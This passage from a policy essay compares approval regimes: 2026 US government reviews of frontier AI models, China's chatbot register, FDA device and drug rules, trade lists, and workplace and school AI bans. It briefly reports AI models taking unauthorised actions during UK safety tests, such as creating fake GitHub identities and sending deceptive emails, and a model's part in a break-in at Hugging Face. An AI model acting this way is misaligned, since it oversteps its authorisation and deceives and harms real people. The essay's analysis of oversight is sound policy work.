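Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before officials step in. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon method would score very low on the first of these. A government could publish a scale like this and state the score at which it will act, but someone other than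 the developer should do the scoring.

### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026) reported that about 20 partners got access on 26 June.

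TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that administration officials worried about attacks on critical infrastructure and thought a staggered release would let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and hostile governments had the model. It was unclear how a customer could qualify for access. OpenAI said the flagship version, Sol, hadn't reached the "critical" level for hacking in the company's own safety rules. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but didn't produce a working one.

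CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. If a model stays current for 10 to 15 months, a 13-day delay takes up about 3 or 4% of its useful life. In the earlier cost example, lowering the share of value lost to waiting from 20% to 4% cuts the cost of a review from 2.99 to about 2.2. With a delay this short, the case for a review depends much more on whether the reviewers find anything.

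The administration's talks with OpenAI may have had some effect. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" after the talks and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". Altman isn't a neutral judge, because he will want officials' goodwill for his next launch.

When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", a White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". That describes the order correctly. But OpenAI had good reason to agree to the government's request, which came within two weeks of the government forcing a rival's newest models off the market. OpenAI said at the time that a staggered rollout wasn't its preferred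 way to release a model.

In July the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The models created fake identities on the programming site GitHub, for example, and sent deceptive emails. A government's tests can therefore cause harm themselves, and the institute is now building tighter network controls. The results don't prove that the American reviewers missed something, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards.

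### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the detailed rules for its voluntary review by the 1 August deadline but decided not to publish them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials showed the final version to staff from invited companies. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies that attended are working largely from memory, Axios reported in September.

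Outsiders know about the framework from people at or near that meeting. According to Nolan, it covers closed models (ones whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials want to see a version that is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with a log of who uses it, and officials from several offices examine it.

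The company's own employees also have limited access to the model during the review. Most approval proposals don't cover what a developer does with a model before release, when some of the harm can happen. For instance, an unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. But a restriction on employee access that begins when a model is nearly ready misses much of its internal use. The framework also has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios.

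Open-weight models are exempt, according to three people who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This exemption is hard to defend on grounds of risk. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so checking a model before release matters most for open-weight models.

There are practical reasons to leave open models out of the framework. They don't yet match the best American closed models, and many come from Chinese companies that would have no reason to volunteer. A review would therefore slow American open models but not their Chinese rivals. Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that administration officials told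 companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

Being exempt could also hurt the developers of open models. Some argue that customers will choose a closed model that looks government-approved over an open one that nobody has checked. But companies trying to catch up with the leaders may be glad to avoid the review.

Secrecy makes it harder for a voluntary scheme to attract participants. People in the industry told Semafor that firms that were not at the briefing might not submit their models because they know too little about the terms. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops companies from sharing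 their models with foreign governments, which would affect testers such as the British institute.

### Astra and the accord

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model that the company rated "critical" for hacking, meaning that it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI itself slowed the release to add safety tests. Axios reported that OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to open it to paying users and outside developers within days, but limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The planned wait was shorter than the one GPT-5.6 had faced, although OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as less dangerous.

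The government may have examined Astra beforehand. The order doesn't require officials or the developer to announce a review, so unless somebody involved reveals it, the public can't tell which of the autumn's models were reviewed or compare them with the rest.

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his term for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies promised to monitor and control their models, set up internal teams to make the controls work, hire independent outside reviewers, and have a board committee check that problems get fixed. None of these steps involves government approval of a release, and China National Radio noted that the accord lists no penalties for breaking the promises.

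Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said AI companies "understand that they have to self-police", and that he would never stifle a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He sees a race with China in which there is no second place. His approach relies on companies making decisions like OpenAI's the day before, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

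Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, thought the accord put too much faith in companies whose models had recently broken into other firms' systems. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised to. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

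### What a company can appeal

Critics from different political camps have said the American system amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval regime, citing the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Thierer expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's rules.

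The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but its greater concern is what a president could do with the same power in secret. For example, officials could name one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or delay a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. The article doesn't allege that either has happened. It recommends that Congress let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

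The *Andibel* conditions are a useful test here. They require objective criteria, a decision within a reasonable time, and reasons that an applicant can challenge in court.

Some secrecy about the criteria is reasonable. If officials published the hacking test, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit the export rule. But this risk doesn't justify hiding which kinds of model are covered or who decides.

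Both delays so far have lasted under three weeks, much less than the waits for food ingredients or new chemicals. But the order's 30-day limit covers only the first stage of a release, and it didn't apply to the export controls. On 12 June, nobody who depended on Fable could have known when it would come back.

The regime does worst on appeals. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer couldn't use it to sue over a review that ran past 30 days. Export-control law also exempts most decisions from the usual court review. A company that agrees to an informal request has even less recourse, because there is no official decision to challenge. The administration avoided a formal licence, so developers also lack the protections that a licensing law can include. The FRONTIER Act would supply some of them.

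### China's register

China openly requires approval for some generative AI services. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots, the company must complete a safety assessment and register the service.

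The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the national office makes the final decision. The application includes the company's own safety assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A technical document from 2024 describes the tests, and a national standard with similar ones followed in 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks and asks for at least 10,000 blocked keywords. It also limits both kinds of error:

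- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer.

The second limit is unusual because most approval regimes set no numerical limit on wrongful blocks. It means a company can't pass just by making its chatbot refuse everything that sounds political. But the company writes its own question bank, so how strict the limit is depends on the questions it chooses.

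The tests mostly concern what a chatbot says. The first group of risks covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and other groups include discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could do well on all of these tests and still be very good at hacking. The register is an allowlist of services, but each listed service must enforce a long denylist of topics, much of it political censorship.

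The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision, and registration has commonly taken several months. An app that only connects to a registered model can use a simpler local procedure. Companies don't need to register a model that they use only for research or internally, so the Measures wouldn't have covered an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

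These numbers show that mandatory approval doesn't have to produce an empty list like New Zealand's. China's list isn't empty because companies there can supply what the regulator asks for. The register doesn't show how many services companies abandoned because they expected a refusal, or how much they had to leave out of the services that were approved.

### Medical devices that contain AI

The FDA has authorised AI products for much longer. By mid-2025 its public list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of them programs that help doctors read scans. Well over 90% reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time it spends waiting for the company to answer questions. Europe's food authority also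 excludes this waiting time from its deadline.

A company can get a device cleared fairly quickly by relying on an earlier device instead of proving everything from the beginning. Each newly cleared device can then serve as the comparison for another, so small differences can add up to a large one. A device with no suitable comparison needs a different and usually slower review.

A program that marks possible strokes on a brain scan does one task, and testers can measure how often it is right. A generative model is harder to assess because it can produce an unlimited variety of answers. In October 2023 the FDA said it hadn't authorised any device that used generative AI, and in November 2024 it asked outside advisers how to evaluate such devices.

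General chatbots mostly fall outside this system, because a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A hospital's stroke detector needs authorisation, but a chatbot generally doesn't, even if people ask it about their headaches. Regulating products by intended use therefore leaves a gap wherever people use a general product for something its maker doesn't advertise.

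| | US review of frontier models | China's register | FDA's 510(k) route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is approval mandatory? | Officially no | Yes, for most public chatbots | Yes |
| Are the criteria public? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a deadline? | 30 days, for the first stage only | None in the Interim Measures | A goal of 90 days, with pauses |
| Can a developer appeal? | The order creates no enforceable rights | The Interim Measures provide no procedure | Yes, within the agency and then in court |

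### Approving the next version in advance

Normally a company needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Suppose a company could improve its stroke detector every month, and each review took three months. Three improved versions would always be waiting for review to finish while hospitals used an outdated one. The company might update the detector only once a year, which would cut its costs but leave known mistakes in place for longer.

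In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a way round this, called a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan when it applies for authorisation, and the agency reviews it along with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe each future change, explain how the company will make and test it, and assess its risks and benefits. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Any other change is subject to the ordinary rules.

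For the stroke detector, a plan might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals. The company could release the new version only if it still found at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans and raised false alarms on no more than 10% of the healthy ones. (These figures are invented.) The plan wouldn't let the company turn the program into a tumour detector.

A plan like this is an allowlist of changes. The list is short enough to write because the company knows roughly what it will want to improve. Each entry comes with a test that the new version must pass, but the company runs that test itself, so the agency still has to inspect records and respond to complaints.

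Congress also dealt with the problem of small changes adding up. A company that compares a new device to an older one must use the version of the older device that the FDA reviewed, not a version changed later under a plan.

Reviewers of frontier models could borrow this idea, most easily for safeguards. Anthropic changed Fable's filters twice in the two months after its launch, once to block the Amazon method and once to let more biology questions through. A plan could let a developer tighten its filters immediately but loosen them only after the new version had blocked a fixed set of harmful requests. Officials wouldn't have to review each adjustment, and biologists would get access sooner.

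Further training is harder to plan for, because it can add abilities that nobody intended, as Moonshot found when its model became better at hacking. The plan could therefore limit the results of training, since a list of permitted kinds of training wouldn't catch this. A developer could release an update at once if its scores on agreed hacking and biology tests had risen by less than a set amount, and would otherwise need a new review. As with medical devices, each update should be compared with the last version that officials reviewed, not the last update.

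## Effects on innovation and use: medicine, trade, industrial licensing and AI at work

A company that expects a long or uncertain review may never start on a product, and products that were never started don't appear in any backlog. Economists estimate this loss by comparing periods, countries or kinds of product with different rules. Most studies find that requiring approval reduces the number of new products, in some cases by more than half, and that small and inexperienced companies lose the most. But few studies isolate the effect of the default, because the amount of evidence companies had to supply usually changed as well, and that seems to matter at least as much.

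### Forty-two new drugs a year, then sixteen

Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object to its safety data within a set time. After thalidomide, Congress required FDA approval before each new drug could be sold. The same law made companies prove that a drug worked, and it tightened the rules for clinical trials and advertising.

In a famous 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much the change in the law had reduced the number of new drugs. By his figures, which Stanford University reprints, an average of 42 drugs a year with new active ingredients reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. His model, which fitted the period before 1962 quite well, predicted 41 a year for the later period if the law hadn't changed, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an essay critical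 of the agency. If the model was right, the change in the law caused almost the whole drop.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effects from those of everything else that changed after 1962. For example, chemists may have already made the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, tested this explanation by comparing the United States with Britain, where controls were much lighter. Research became less productive in both countries, as it would if good ideas were running out, so the law probably wasn't the only cause. But the research cost of each new drug rose more in the United States, and they estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled it there. Their comparison covers only two countries, and many of the same multinational companies worked in both.

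Grabowski and Vernon also counted which companies the new drugs came from.

| | 1957–61 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 76 |
| Companies with at least one | 51 | 23 |
| Early sales of those drugs | $1,220 million | $727 million |
| Four largest companies' share of those early sales | 24% | 49% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 27% | 26% |

The number of new drugs fell by two-thirds, but their combined sales in the first three years fell by only 40%, which suggests that many of the missing drugs would have sold less than average. The biggest companies came to dominate new drugs without gaining share in the overall drug market. Grabowski and Vernon thought large multinationals could better afford the higher costs and could launch drugs abroad while they waited for the FDA. In 1960–62, two-thirds of the American discoveries sold in Britain had gone on sale in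 the United States first. By 1972–74, about two-thirds went on sale in the United States later than in Britain or weren't yet sold there, although the newest drugs had had little time to reach the American market.

Peltzman concluded that having fewer drugs hurt patients overall, because they lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. He estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a tax of about 5–10% on all prescriptions, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Critics asked how he could know how many of the missing drugs were worthless, which is hard to determine because they were never made.

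### The price of going first

The FDA's rules for high-risk medical devices, such as heart stents and breast implants, put the company that invents a new kind of device at a disadvantage. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of each kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval than the ones that followed. By a rough calculation, this delay adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

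The main cause of the delay seems to have been that neither the company nor the agency knew what evidence would be enough. Unfamiliar technology didn't explain much of it. The Smith School of Business's *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that when the FDA published guidance for nine kinds of device, later applicants' approval times fell by about 40%. Companies short of money made up a 25–52% smaller share of first applicants than of later ones.

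Approval records omit inventors who gave up before applying. The agency may also publish guidance only after it understands a device, so some of the improvement may have come from the agency's experience rather than the guidance. Even so, the result is evidence against keeping criteria secret, as the American framework for frontier models does, especially when a small developer has the first model with a new ability.

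China sped up its drug approvals considerably. At the end of 2014 its drug agency had a backlog of 18,597 applications and about 70 reviewers. From 2015 it raised its fees, published its criteria and hired more staff, and by 2018 it had about 800 reviewers. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compared 109 drug categories, in some of which approval times fell much more than in others. An extra 227-day cut in approval time was associated with 68% more applications to begin human trials in 2018–2021, and new companies accounted for half of the increase.

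Chinese drug research became more original overall because the new companies tended to work on more original drugs than the old ones. Drugs within a given category didn't become more original. The main weakness of this evidence is that the reform changed fees, staffing and criteria together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Also, few of the new drugs had received final approval by the time of the study. The default changed too in July 2018, when the drug agency announced that a company could begin a trial if the agency hadn't objected within 60 working days. Deemed approval therefore applied to trials for most of 2018–2021, but companies still needed the agency's approval to sell a drug.

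### Contact lenses and ventilator tubing

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need full approval with clinical evidence. Class II devices typically go through the 510(k) route, as most AI devices have. Most Class I devices need only a registered factory. The agency sometimes moves an established type of device to a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares these reclassified types with similar types that stayed in their class.

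| | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
| Patents | 140–337% more | 62% more, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New companies entering | 600% more | 72% more |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious harm | No clear change, though hospitalisations may have risen | 61–71% fewer hospitalisations |

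The move from Class II to Class I comes closest to a change of default, because it removes the review. But the move from Class III to Class II, which keeps the review and requires less evidence, had a much larger effect on innovation. In one survey of mostly young companies, the Class III process cost an average of $75 million and the 510(k) route $24 million, so moving from Class III to Class II saves a company more money than moving from Class II to Class I.

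The 600% increase was from a low base. Before the change, each device type attracted about one new company every ten years, and afterwards about seven. Companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced.

Rogers attributes the surprising fall in injuries after the FDA removed a review to liability. In the 1990s, clearance through the 510(k) route gave manufacturers considerable protection against lawsuits, and they lost it when a device moved to Class I. Two other results support this explanation. As Shavell's theory predicts, safety improved less among small companies, which can go bankrupt before paying large damages. And safety didn't improve when the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, after their makers had already lost that protection. So removing the review probably worked as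 well as it did because the threat of lawsuits partly replaced it.

The biggest weakness is that the FDA chose which devices to move, and it chose established types that looked relatively safe. Rogers also finds that moving a device early, while people are still discovering how it can fail, may increase the risk. The result therefore applies much better to a new chest-scan reader that resembles many existing ones than to a frontier model with unprecedented abilities.

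The exact percentages also warrant some caution. An earlier draft, *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023), put the fall in hospitalisations after a move to Class I at 93–97%. It also found that patents filed after such a move received 330–1,070% more citations, compared with 87% in the later version. The direction of these effects stayed the same, but their size depended heavily on the comparison group and method.

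### Thirty-nine stents or eleven

Approval can also increase the use of new products if buyers can't judge quality for themselves. In an example with invented numbers, half of all new heart stents are better than the old kind, by an amount worth 100 to the patient, and the other half are worse by 150. If surgeons can't tell them apart, a new stent leaves the patient worse off by 25 on average, so surgeons use none of them. If a trial identifies the better half, surgeons can use those, and each patient who gets one gains 100.

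*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) looked for this effect in stent sales from 2004 to 2013. The EU required manufacturers to show that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required evidence that it was effective. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it ten months earlier. But researchers had published a clinical trial for 85% of the stents that the FDA approved, compared with 20% of those sold only in Europe.

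European hospitals could learn from the American trials. When a stent already on sale in Europe was in an American trial, European doctors began to use it more, and their use became steadier. Use of stents without an American trial showed neither change. Grennan and Town estimated that the European market would shrink significantly without any testing, and that patients and companies together would gain most if European trials lasted at least 16 or 17 months longer. American requirements were about right by this measure.

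Peltzman's critics can cite this as evidence that a strict regulator's benefits may outweigh its drawbacks. The evidence is limited, though, because stents are one product, sold to specialists who read trials closely, and Grennan and Town don't fully model companies' decisions to invent new ones. Writing for LSE, they advise caution in applying the result to other products.

The result is also clearer evidence for testing than for banning untested products, because European doctors learned from the trials while the stents were already on sale. Grennan and Town estimate that the total benefit would rise by 15–18% if monitoring after release provided as much information as a trial at no extra cost. But Europe had no systematic data linking each stent to patient outcomes, and doctors learned almost nothing from everyday use.

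### After India's licences

Under a 1951 law, an Indian company in a key industry needed a government licence to open a factory, expand one significantly, start a new product line or move. Critics called the system the Licence Raj. The government dropped the requirement for about a third of industries in 1985 and for most of the rest in 1991. This replaced a default-deny regime with a short list of industries that still needed licences, such as those making hazardous products and "articles of elitist consumption".

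Aghion, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization*, compared industries that no longer needed licences with those that still did, in 16 states from 1980 to 1997. The number of factories rose by about 6% after an industry stopped needing licences, so licensing had been keeping some companies out. Output rose by about 3% on average, but this increase was not statistically significant.

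Results varied widely around that average, with output rising in nine states and falling in seven. Each state had amended the national law on labour disputes in its own way, and Aghion and colleagues scored the amendments as favouring workers or employers. After the reform, industries grew more in states whose amendments favoured employers, probably because companies expanded there and prices fell, which forced weaker factories elsewhere to shrink or close.

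By 1997, manufacturing output was about 10% higher in Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu, and 18% lower in West Bengal, than it would have been if labour law had made no difference to the national reform's effect.

India also cut tariffs and admitted more foreign investment in the 1990s, but the result held when the researchers accounted for both. The data cover only registered factories, which produced about 9% of the states' output. They also cover only industries that existed throughout the 18 years, so they would miss a new industry that the reform made possible. And the data measure output, not innovation; a new factory may just make more of an old product. The study's most useful lesson for other licensing systems is that the need for permission may not be the only thing holding companies back. A hospital that no longer needs approval for an AI tool may still lack the staff or computers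 to use it.

### Promises about services

Trade agreements use both allowlists and denylists, but the lists define what governments promise, so their defaults have less effect than they appear to. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a government lists the services it promises to open to foreign suppliers. If it leaves out architecture, it may still admit foreign architects, but it hasn't promised to.

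The GATS is an allowlist of services with a denylist of restrictions for each service. It distinguishes four ways of selling a service abroad. A foreign architect can email the drawings, receive a client who travels to the architect's country, open an office in the client's country, or travel to the client. For each of these, the government states any limits on access to the market and any ways it treats foreigners worse than locals, which makes eight entries for every service it lists. It might list architecture but cap foreign ownership of a local office at 49%.

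The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and many later agreements instead cover every service, including ones not yet invented, unless a government enters a reservation. Supporters of this approach expect it to open more markets, partly because it makes governments consider what they lose with each exception.

Adlung and Mamdouh (2013), in *How to Design Trade Agreements in Services*, argue that the choice between positive and negative lists has little effect and that political will decides the result. Their best evidence is that governments got very different results with the same kind of list. Most made shallow promises when they negotiated the GATS, but about 70 went much further on telecommunications and finance in talks that lasted until 1997. Countries that joined the WTO later also promised more. Among the regional agreements in one survey, 29 used positive lists and 32 used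 negative ones, so many governments that wanted to go beyond the GATS kept its positive-list method.

The lists are also a poor guide to what governments actually do, because a government can open a market without promising to keep it open. Adlung and Mamdouh cite an estimate that the GATS promises were 2.3 times as restrictive as the rules governments applied in practice.

Both of them worked for the WTO when they wrote this, so they were defending their own institution's agreement. Governments also choose their type of list, so it is hard to separate the list's effect from what those governments wanted. Their argument is most convincing for services that already exist, since negotiators can go through those one by one and reach the same result with either type of list. For a service that appears later, the default matters more, though the wording of an entry can override it. The United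 States listed "other recreational services" in its GATS commitments, and in 2005 the WTO's judges decided that this covered online gambling, which the United States said it had never meant to open.

### China's shrinking lists

In 2013 the new free-trade zone in Shanghai published a list of 190 restrictions on foreign investors and generally let them invest in anything else without case-by-case approval. China later adopted a similar list for the whole country. By March 2026 the national list had 29 items, none of them restricting manufacturing, according to CGTN (2026). MLex (2026) reports that the government has promised more cuts by 2030, in services such as telecommunications, education and healthcare.

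China has another negative list that applies to all companies, Chinese and foreign. The Pudong government's *Negative list updated to further ease market access* (2025) says the list shrank from 117 items to 106 in April 2025. Some items are banned outright, but others are allowed with a government permit, so the list itself includes approval regimes.

A shorter denylist isn't always more open. The Shanghai zone cut its list from 190 items to 139 in 2014. By the zone's own account, only 14 of the 51 deletions opened something to foreign investors. Another 14 were restrictions that applied equally to Chinese companies, and 23 were items that officials merged or reclassified. One broad item, such as a ban on a whole industry, can also block more than ten narrow ones do.

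Investment doesn't simply follow the length of the list, either. In the first 11 months of 2025, foreign investment into China fell 7.5% while the number of new foreign-owned companies rose 16.9%, according to Jiemian's *China expands foreign investment incentives, revised catalogue to take effect in 2026*. Tariffs, politics and the state of the economy affect both figures, so neither measures the list's effect.

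A better test needs industries that opened at different times. In *Identifying FDI Spillovers*, Yi Lu, Zhigang Tao and Lianming Zhu (2017) used the changes China made to its foreign investment rules when it joined the WTO. They compared industries that the government opened further with industries that it didn't, and found that more foreign investment made Chinese companies in the same industry less productive on average. The study covers an older set of rules and measures productivity, not new products. Joining the WTO also changed much else at the same time. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a more permissive list helps every company it affects.

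### Approved tools at work

Many employers let staff use only AI tools that the company has approved. They worry, for example, that someone will paste customer records into a service with no contract to protect the data. Staff can easily get around such an allowlist by using their own phones.

Surveys suggest that many workers use AI tools without their employer's approval. In a 2023 Salesforce survey of more than 14,000 workers in 14 countries, 28% were using generative AI at work. Of those, more than half had used tools without their employer's formal approval, and 40% had used banned tools. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published in 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to breaking company policy with it, and more than half said they had hidden their use.

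Microsoft and LinkedIn reported in 2024 that 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools, but many of their employers had no rule about this, so the figure doesn't measure how many people broke one. Salesforce, Microsoft and KPMG also sell products or advice to companies that want approved AI, which gives them a reason to publicise unapproved use. All three surveys are also old, given how much the technology has changed since.

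None of them compares the same workplace before and after it adopted a list, so they don't show how much use a list prevents. Suppose 60 employees at a company use outside chatbots. The company approves one chatbot and blocks the others on its network. Of the 60, 30 switch to the approved chatbot, 10 stop using AI, and 20 keep using outside chatbots on their phones. The company's records now show no visits to outside chatbots, and a manager might conclude that all 60 are obeying the rule.

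Only the ten who stopped have lost the benefit of AI. They and the thirty who switched no longer send data to outside services. The twenty using phones still do, and the company can no longer see what they send. For that group, the ban may be worse than allowing AI use and monitoring it. The company would learn more from an anonymous survey than from its network records, especially if the survey asked which tasks people use each tool for.

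After Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks, creating a rare natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) used more than 8,000 GitHub accounts to compare the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools for bypassing internet blocks much more.

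So the ban caused a short disruption, after which much of the use probably continued undetected. However, programmers are unusually good at getting around blocks, and an accountant might have stopped using AI. The study also covers work on only one website, which is just part of a programmer's job.

An employer can reduce hidden use by approving a tool about as good as those employees already have, and by answering requests for new ones quickly. If the legal department takes three months to approve a transcription tool, an employee who needs one this week will probably use one without approval. ToolFence's second model similarly let agents add to their list during a task.

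### Chatbots at school

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted generative AI. New York City banned its use by elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week. Los Angeles had already blocked ChatGPT on its network in December 2022, and New York had followed in January 2023 but dropped its ban that May.

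Schools and employers have different reasons to restrict chatbots. A company wants the report written and mainly cares how the data are handled, while a teacher sets an essay so that the student practises writing. If a chatbot writes the essay, the student loses that practice even if no data leak. A ban can therefore do some good even if students break it at home, because it protects the work they do in class, where a teacher can see them.

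Homework is much harder to protect, because a student with a phone can use a chatbot in the evening without leaving a record on the school's network. Students will sometimes have the chatbot do their work and sometimes have it explain a problem they didn't understand in class. A ban prohibits both, and it discourages students from asking a teacher how to tell them apart. Students whose parents can guide them at home may also keep more of the benefit than others.

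The restrictions are too recent to have shown much effect on learning. New York's rule allows a useful comparison because it covers eighth-graders but not ninth-graders, so researchers could track both groups' AI use and schoolwork from before the ban onward. If eighth-graders' homework stayed much more polished than their in-class writing, their AI use had probably moved home. If they reported less use in anonymous surveys and their homework came to resemble their classwork, more of it had probably stopped. Because ninth-graders are older and usually in a different school, researchers would need to compare how each group changed over time, not just their essays.
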